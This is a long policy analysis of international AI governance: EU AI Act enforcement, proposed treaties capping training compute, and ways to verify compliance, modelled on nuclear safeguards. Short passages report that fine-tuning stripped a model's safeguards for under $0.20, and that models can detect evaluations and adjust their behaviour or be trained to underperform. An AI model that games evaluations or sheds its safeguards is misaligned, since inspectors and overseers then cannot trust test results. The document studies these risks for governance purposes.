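Access matters because a model can give harmless answers to ordinary prompts and still have a dangerous ability that a more thorough test would reveal. Evaluators who can retrain the model or inspect its internal calculations are more likely to find it. This access also exposes more of the developer's secrets, so a standard must specify who may see which information and how evaluators should protect it.

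The Act also requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for openly released models. Unlike Trager and colleagues' plan, the Act does not require a licence before release, so the Commission has to find a problem and act on it.

The duties that the EU AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act is useful as a draft of an international standard, but four months of enforcement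 is too short a period to show whether it changes how developers behave.

The Act also exempts systems meant exclusively for military, defence or national security use, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exemptions across its sample. Trager and colleagues likewise limit certification to civilian AI, because they expect military agreements to take longer. A state could therefore pass every audit while its armed forces trained a model without outside scrutiny.

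### A model from an uncertified state

Suppose a company in an uncertified state trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to customers in a certified one. If the customers use it over the internet, the certified state's regulator can demand test results, forbid local businesses from buying access and order app stores to remove the product. The developer has a reason to cooperate, since it earns money only while customers can reach the service. Some individuals would get around a ban, but few banks or hospitals would take the risk.

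The same model is much harder to detect inside other products. A factory in a third country might use it to design machine parts and export them. Customs officers could not tell from a finished part which model helped design it, so they would have to rely on paperwork. Trager and colleagues mention forestry, where auditors follow certified wood through each company that handles it. Auditors can do this because the wood physically moves between companies, but a model used to design a part does not travel with it.

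Downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, create a more serious problem because anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own computers. The certified state could order websites to delete the files and stop local companies from using them, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A developer that gives its model away may also have no sales to lose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run compressed versions on home computers.

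Users can also remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They used a closed OpenAI model, so the weakness also affects models that users cannot download. But a company that controls access to its model can close a customer's account, and nobody has that control over a copy on a private computer. EU guidelines make someone who alters a model responsible for it only if the change is significant. By default, this means using more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

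A good standard could deal with part of this by requiring developers to test the model without its safeguards before publishing the weights, and to withhold them if the model proved dangerous in that state. But only the country where the developer works can reliably enforce such a rule before publication, and in this example that country is the uncertified one. Certification could still discourage the release if the developer wanted to sell other products abroad, but otherwise it would do very little.

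### Where certification could fail

FATF's figures show how easily states can comply on paper. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021), a study of certificates for AI systems and organisations, warns that a certificate may not reflect what its holder does in practice. Trager and colleagues would have auditors judge results as well as laws, as FATF does. In AI, an auditor could ask for cases in which the regulator delayed a release or made a developer repeat its tests. If there are none, the regulator may be doing nothing, or the companies it oversees may be very careful.

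Standards can also fall behind the technology. Cihon and colleagues recommend that certificates emphasise practices of lasting value, such as training for developers, and that certifiers update the technical criteria as AI changes. An international standard could similarly fix the duty to test and let experts revise the tests every few months. National laws would then have to refer to the current version of the tests, so that parliaments did not need to vote on each revision. Founding an international body need not take long. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But ICAO's audits became compulsory only 55 years later, which suggests that the founding should not be treated as the main achievement.

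Frequent revision of the standards would give more influence to large AI companies, because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models. They can also afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, tries to limit industry's influence by giving environmental, social and economic interests equal voting power. A similar rule could help an AI body, but it would not fix a national regulator that had grown too close to its industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration, then one of the most respected aviation regulators in the world, let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

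Finding staff is the main difficulty for poor states. Aviation authorities still lack qualified inspectors, and AI evaluators are scarcer and more expensive. Trager and colleagues suggest that the International AI Organization could monitor companies directly for any state that asked, while the state handled only penalties. Direct monitoring would save money and could be more convincing than monitoring by a weak national regulator. It would also bring back foreign inspectors, though few of these states have frontier laboratories with secrets to protect. Without this help, export restrictions could cut poor countries off from AI because they could not afford the paperwork, even if nobody there was building anything dangerous.

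The design also assumes that states outside the system need its members' markets more than members need those states' AI. In aviation this was usually true, because an airline from a small country gains a lot from flying to New York or Paris. In AI, the United States is both a huge market and the leading supplier. If it stayed uncertified, members would have to give up many of the best models or ignore their own rule. The United States can also cut off access first. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that Anthropic took its newest models offline in June to comply with the US order against foreign access. Macron replied that American firms could lose value if their government switched off access at will, which suggests that each side depends on the other.

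He later proposed tying market access to the Paris Call's principles, dpa-AFX reported. This has a clear advantage over waiting for a new organisation, because the EU could start alone, as the FAA did in aviation, and an international audit could follow. But until the signatories have built the evaluation framework promised in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a regulator could check little more than whether a company had signed. The EU would also have to decide how to treat Google and Meta, which were not among the first signatories and whose products hundreds of millions of Europeans use.

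## Treaties that would limit the training of advanced AI

A certified state could still let its companies train ever larger models, as long as it regulated them to the agreed standard. Some researchers and campaigners instead want states to agree that nobody may train a model beyond a certain size until scientists know how to control it. None of the three calls that leaders issued in autumn 2026 goes this far. These proposals have not been put into practice, but the older treaties they copy have long track records.

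### What a treaty could limit

A limit on training compute is the easiest to write into a treaty, because a developer can estimate the FLOP before a run begins and the number means the same in every country. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. A treaty could also limit chips, which inspectors can count and only a few companies make, but the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one.

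A limit on measured capabilities would most directly target what people fear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer such a limit, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The limit would therefore apply only once the dangerous model existed and someone could steal it. Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict.

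Limits on research would slow the improvements that make a compute limit obsolete, but it is hard to decide which research to restrict, since one discovery can improve both a medical program and a frontier model. Limits on deployment are more familiar to regulators and can cover models that already exist, but they would leave training unrestricted.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a 15-article treaty that would limit compute, chips and research. The institute, an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Article I would commit each state not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and at least not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere.

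Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is meant to produce superintelligence. Members would not have to prove intent, but the presumption would also cover a company that only wanted a better translation program.

Article III gives control to an Executive Council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would need the Council's approval after thirty days. Under Article XIV, the Council could also amend the treaty, while other members could only suggest changes. Two governments can act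 faster than 190, but the other members would be signing a treaty that those two could rewrite without their consent. The consensus rule would also let either power block a surprise inspection of its own sites, so its rival would have to rely on spies and satellites.

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Trager and colleagues would instead require a licence at that size. Many existing models are over the limit, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Companies could keep running such models but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

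A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, so a Brazilian university that wanted to train a mid-sized model would need the consent of two foreign governments. The technical body could allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs large enough to be banned, unless the United States or China objected.

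Article V would require states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. States would have 120 days to bring these clusters into declared facilities and list the location, type, number and connections of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Articles VI and VII would extend monitoring to chip factories and to how the chips are used.

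Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach work that the technical body had prohibited, though research on particular uses such as drug discovery would remain legal. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it.

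The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the draft, but the compute limit would not last without them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half the registration threshold. Articles IX to XIII cover the monitoring of research, inspections, disputes, penalties and tests of permitted models.

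The draft concentrates on training and leaves the use of existing models mostly free, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought those models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption has become less plausible. By 2026 Scher had come to expect that, when any agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues regard as more invasive.

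### How the compute thresholds work, and how they erode

The limits on compute and chips depend on each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, taking about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume that a run achieves 50 per cent and uses less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

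| Training compute | Rule above this level | 16 H100s at 40 per cent | With the faster assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The limit on further training looks like the weakest of the three. The owner of an unregistered cluster could exceed it within months. Improving an existing model is also probably the cheapest way to get a better one, since somebody else has already paid for most of the training.

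These times also assume that training methods don't improve. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell threefold each year, it would be 27 times lower after three years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 3.7 × 10^22, and 16 chips could train it in 67 days rather than five years. To restore the original five years, states would have to register any cluster with more than about 0.6 of an H100's computing power, which means tracking single chips. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible or morally acceptable.

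Estimates of the rate vary widely. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI and others, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, or 6 to about 150 over three years. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year.

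Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. But Scher also cites 2025 research that found several of the most important improvements have different effects at small and large scale. If they mainly help large training runs, a small hidden cluster would gain less than the average rate suggests.

### The nuclear bargain and Belfield's version for AI

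The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but may not pass them on. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member, including the five, promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty reinforces this bargain by allowing members to supply nuclear material and equipment to countries without weapons only under safeguards.

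The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 members. Besides the five original nuclear powers, only four countries are known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Most observers give the NPT some credit for keeping the number this low. The promise of disarmament has been less successful, because all five original powers still have nuclear weapons. Finke counts 95 signatories to a 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, and none of them has any.

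In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) copies this arrangement but wants frontier training to continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the chip supply chain, so a small group could start the scheme. A state outside the agreement could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips soon become outdated.

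Belfield would begin extra scrutiny at a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which he expects to rise so that it covers only the largest models. Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's initial threshold, and might have to lower the limit further.

Belfield's bargain includes nothing like the NPT's promise of disarmament. The leading states could keep training stronger models while they decided, through the agency, who else should get chips. He accepts that critics may see the same unfair divide as in the NPT, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates may resent it. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. It would then not supervise China, the second-strongest AI power, and could only try to deny it chips, as American export controls already do.

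### When limits end and what withdrawal does

Scher and colleagues think a halt might last decades. Before lifting it, they would want, among other things, several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. But the draft treaty's articles include no such requirement. The treaty has no end date, and because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

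This omission is normal. Finke compared eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none included terms for ending once it had achieved its purpose. He considers several ways to fill the gap. A fixed end date is simple, but companies could spend the final months preparing to resume at full speed. A council of experts could judge whether the danger had passed, but governments might reject its verdict because they cared more than the experts about, for example, unemployment.

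States could also require that a model pass a safety test, though passing may be weak evidence that the model is safe. In a case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours and found no way to make a protected model produce harmful answers in all ten test cases. After the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the members would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Because an extension needs agreement, a single state could end the limits by withholding its consent until the treaty expired, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues one of the two leading powers could keep them in place. A government's preference will probably depend on whether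 it fears training resuming too soon more than it fears a permanent halt.

Both plans also let a state leave early because of extraordinary events, as many arms control treaties do. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the state would have to give up or disable its registered chips and chipmaking equipment. Other states could still act against it afterwards, using force as a last resort. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. He worries that a country outside the treaty could suddenly catch up while members are still bound by it. A short notice period lets members respond to such a rival sooner, but it also leaves them less time to prepare when one of them withdraws.

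North Korea invoked the NPT's version of this clause, which requires three months' notice. It had joined the treaty in 1985. In 1993, the IAEA found that its own measurements did not match North Korea's declarations and asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but it collapsed in late 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

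North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution. It argued that only one day of its 1993 notice period remained, so the withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many members still consider the withdrawal invalid, but their objection had little practical effect. The treaty did not require North Korea to hand over its reactor or the used fuel from which it could extract plutonium. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council responded with sanctions that did not end the programme.

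The duty to surrender chips is meant to prevent a repeat, but it depends on the departing state's cooperation. A small country that imports its chips might comply. Nobody could force the United States or China to surrender theirs without risking a war, and if either left, the treaty would probably end. Their chips would still be in place, so training could restart quickly. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

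### The case for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban on developing superintelligence argue that nobody knows how to control it and that a single failure could kill everyone. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that states could enforce a ban now because advanced AI needs huge data centres and chips from a handful of companies. He warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware may end this dependence within a few years. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, agree on little else but both called for a ban in 2025.

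Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the costs. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or higher, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, and all the figures are personal judgements. Still, a much smaller risk of extinction would be worth reducing, so the case for a ban depends largely on whether it would work. Miotti points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is weak evidence that treaties work, because 23 of those years passed before states signed the NPT, and fear of retaliation may explain it better.

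Other proposed treaties would slow AI development or attach conditions to it. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is also in this group. Conditional limits would do less harm than a ban if the danger turned out to be small. Supporters of a ban reply that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, so governments might tighten the conditions too late.

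Opponents of limits can argue that people would lose benefits. The draft permits specialised AI for medicine and science, but a stronger general model might help in ways that no specialised one could. Limits could also entrench the leading companies. Under the draft, an American company could keep selling a model it had trained with a hundred times the permitted compute, and nobody could lawfully train a competing model.

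In a related argument, *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that restricting access to downloadable models would make countries without their own chips more dependent on foreign providers and lead some users to smuggled hardware and unsupervised services. US prosecutors, for example, broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the 2025 price, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s. The largest data centres have more than 100,000, but 5,000 running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in about six days.

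A treaty could make cheating more attractive, because a state that secretly trained a stronger model would gain a bigger lead if everyone else had stopped. Scher and colleagues call this incentive illusory, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy the cheater too. But a government might trust its own scientists to keep control, or might want only a better cyberweapon and plan to stop well short of superintelligence. Fear of that outcome would not deter either government, so the treaty would need a way to catch them before they finished training.

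## How compliance could be verified

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. Under an AI treaty, a state could cheat by lying about what its known data centres do, or by building others in secret. The IAEA has faced both problems with nuclear material, and most plans for verifying AI agreements borrow from its methods.

### How nuclear safeguards work

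Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. Operators keep accounts of what enters, leaves and remains, and inspectors check these accounts against the material. The inspectors count items, weigh some of them and measure their radiation, which reveals the uranium or plutonium inside even if the label is wrong.

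Between inspections, cameras record storage areas and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors also compare a facility's declared design with the actual building, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. The IAEA bases its effort on roughly how much material a state would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency aims to notice within about a month if that much plutonium goes missing in a form ready for weapons use.

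Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its reactor fuel. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors far wider powers to search the country. According to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, the press had speculated for years about secret work, but there was no hard information, and the few leads came from national governments.

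By the end of its second inspection, the team had concluded that Iraq was secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets. The IAEA's report says that Iraqis removed material from the sites after the chief inspector ordered them to leave everything in place. The inspectors' photographs strengthened their suspicion that the material belonged to the enrichment programme.

One member of the IAEA's board said the discovery proved that the agency could respond to undeclared activity "given the appropriate tools", according to the agency's record of the debate. But Iraq had just lost a war and was in no position to refuse. In an interview for PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector called these "dream conditions for verification", but nobody could impose them on the United States or China.

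The IAEA's board then confirmed that the agency must check whether states' declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that helps inspectors do this. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium particles, which are very hard to clean away.

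By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Even with the protocol, it takes years to establish that a state is hiding no nuclear material. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that, for 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. For 61 others that had accepted the protocol, it could confirm this only for declared material because it was still investigating whether they had undeclared material.

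Inspectors can also lose access suddenly. According to IAEA (2025), the agency stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel attacked the country in June 2025. In the following months, it could not confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to up to 60 per cent.

### Where AI resembles uranium and where it does not

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen factories could make the more advanced generations of chips in 2023. The biggest data centres are also hard to hide, since 100,000 H100 chips draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Large stocks of AI chips are in relatively few places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud services offering such chips in only 30 countries.

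Accounting for nuclear material can reveal a theft because less plutonium remains than the records show. This method works badly for software, because someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy might fit on a few portable drives.

Inspectors have no instrument that measures a model's capability as a detector measures uranium, so they have to rely on evaluations, which may look for the wrong abilities. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model would need. Chips are also lawful products with many legitimate users. The same machines could train a banned model one week and forecast the weather the next, so inspectors would have to check how they are used.

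Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task down into four questions:

- Did developers train and use their declared models in the way they claim?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, follow the rules?
- Are known data centres doing any large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared?

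A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap, so a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. These are much easier to detect than the clusters of more than 16 chips that would have to be registered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The table lists the main methods. Its ratings for methods that depend on hardware follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026.

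| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Serial numbers, sales and customs data, checks on a sample of chips | A list of owners and locations | Trade data usable now, a registry in the near term |
| Site detection | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use | Places that may hold undeclared chips | Usable now for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Access to buildings, equipment and records | A comparison of the site with its declaration | Usable now |
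| On-chip mechanisms | Measurements from inside the chip | A signed record of its location, software or total computation | Location checks in the near term, metering after more research |
| Workload classification | Power use, network traffic and chip activity | A judgement on whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| Re-running training | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Evidence that the declared run produced the model | Needs research |
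| Model evaluation | Access to the model | Test results | Usable now, but cannot rule out hidden abilities |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Statements from staff | Leads and contradictions | Usable now |

### Counting chips

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would give each chip an identifier that is hard to copy, and sellers would record each new owner until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would check a sample of entries against the physical chips. Customs data could help them spot a country that imports far more chips than it seems to use.

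Smugglers can falsify records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that a network US prosecutors broke up in 2025 used false shipping papers to hide where its Nvidia chips were going. A new registry would also have to trace chips that are already in use. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. States might also have to track the most powerful consumer graphics cards or limit their capabilities, because Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that these cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

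Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a register lists a million chips and their owners have secretly diverted 1 per cent of them. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be, so the chance that *n* checks all find nothing wrong is about 0.99 to the power of *n*. This first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 299, which means that checking 299 chips gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The number would be almost the same for a stock of ten million with the same share diverted.

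This calculation needs several assumptions:

- The register is complete, since inspectors cannot sample a chip that nobody registered.
- Inspectors choose chips at random from the whole stock, and owners learn of the choice too late to move chips around.
- Inspectors can reach every chip they choose and can tell it from a substitute.
- They can find out why a chip is missing. If 0.5 per cent of chips had disappeared through breakage or clerical error, a sample of 299 would typically include one or two of them.

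Visiting a few data centres and checking many chips in each would be cheaper. But if all the diverted chips came from one data centre, inspectors might never visit it, and 299 checks would no longer give 95 per cent confidence.

Diverting 1 per cent of a million H100s would provide 10,000 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in about three days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to detect a diversion of 0.1 per cent, and about 171,000 to detect the loss of only 16 chips from a million. Sampling therefore suits an agreement about the largest training runs much better than one that tries to track every small cluster.

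Chips could also help to prove their location. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places could narrow down the location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method can show that a chip has left the region its owner declared, but not what the chip is doing. If a chip stops replying, inspectors still have to work out whether somebody smuggled it or just unplugged it.

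### Finding data centres and looking inside

Large data centres show up in satellite images, and infrared cameras can pick up their heat. Electricity records and orders for specialised equipment provide further clues. These methods are good at finding places to investigate but poor at showing what happens there. Climate models and other scientific computing also use a lot of power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often monitors would mistake such work for AI training.

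Small sites are much harder to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier systems are far larger, and nobody knows whether the method can scale to match them. Harack and colleagues assume it will, so their plans would extend monitoring to small data centres.

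Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He expects it to get worse as AI systems take over more AI research, because a hidden project would then need chips but hardly any human experts.

At a known site, inspectors could compare the number and type of chips with the owner's declaration. They could also look for rooms or cables not shown on the plans, preferably during construction. None of this requires new technology, but it takes a lot of staff. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities.

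Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, but they could be allowed to read the code it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this could reveal a large training run without any new verification hardware, though the chips' owners would lose privacy and security. A single inspection would also give little evidence of what the chips run afterwards. Permanent inspectors would help, and the paper gives the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

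The closest precedent for inspecting suspected secret sites is the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. But no member has ever used this power. Demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which governments may avoid unless they are already fairly sure of a violation. An AI treaty with the same rule could have the same problem.

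### Monitoring what chips do

Some plans would make the chip report its activity. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner might tamper with them. A stronger design would put the chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the processor would erase its secret keys, so it could no longer produce valid reports.

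*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If they started now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034. States could speed this up by replacing existing chips, but Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

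They also doubt that current security features could withstand a determined state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data during processing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the protection does not have to be perfect. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but it would struggle to alter thousands without leaving traces that inspectors could find. A more serious danger is that the state could build a flaw into the design or manufacture and so affect an entire production run.

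Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to network cables and power supplies. Harack and colleagues think that states might design, build and deploy such devices within months with a concentrated effort. That seems optimistic for a worldwide system. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

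Power sensors would let inspectors compare the work chips could have done with what their owner declared, within a margin of error. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors can account for this only to within 5 per cent, they could miss 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the draft treaty's threshold for a ban but about 50 times its threshold for requiring approval.

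Workload classification uses similar measurements to identify the type of job. Software trained on data from a research computing centre recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tested how well it works when an owner tries to disguise the job. Even without deception, it could raise too many false alarms. If the software examined 100,000 jobs, of which 100 were forbidden, and misclassified 5 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would catch 95 of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flag 4,995 others. The classifier could help inspectors decide what to examine next, but its result alone would not justify an accusation.

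Re-running part of the training gives more specific evidence. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the code and data used in between. Inspectors then pick an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, repeat the computation and compare their result with the next copy. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals in a way that a repeat would expose, 59 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. In a run with 10,000 intervals, these checks would use about 0.6 per cent of the original compute.

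Two runs of the same training can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so inspectors who re-run a developer's training have to allow some difference, and a cheater could try to stay within it. A developer might also fabricate records that pass the test. Re-running covers only the training that a developer declares, so it cannot reveal a secret run on the same chips. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-running with power sensors, which could show that the chips had done more work than the declared run required.

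*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could compare this record with the developer's account, but they would still need other tests to decide whether the work was allowed.

### Testing models and questioning staff

Evaluating a model can provide some evidence of a violation even when inspectors know little about how a company trained it. Scher argues that if a treaty had stopped the growth of compute and research, a sudden gain in ability would suggest that someone was cheating. But abilities are hard to predict, so an unexpected gain would justify an investigation without proving a violation. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which they would not have if the project was secret.

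Low scores are even less conclusive. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training records does not solve this. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Nuclear inspectors do not face this difficulty because uranium's enrichment level does not change in response to an inspection.

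People who work on AI could reveal violations that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, 529 in Meta's Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in Google's Gemini paper. Keeping that many people quiet would be difficult. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in private, so that an employer could not easily tell who had reported something. Scher suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

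Interviews can turn up contradictions even if nobody intends to reveal anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question a facility's staff. But a government could use a small, carefully chosen team and threaten anyone who talked. Lie detectors would not solve this, because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. Interviews will also become less useful if AI systems do more of the work, since fewer people will know about each project.

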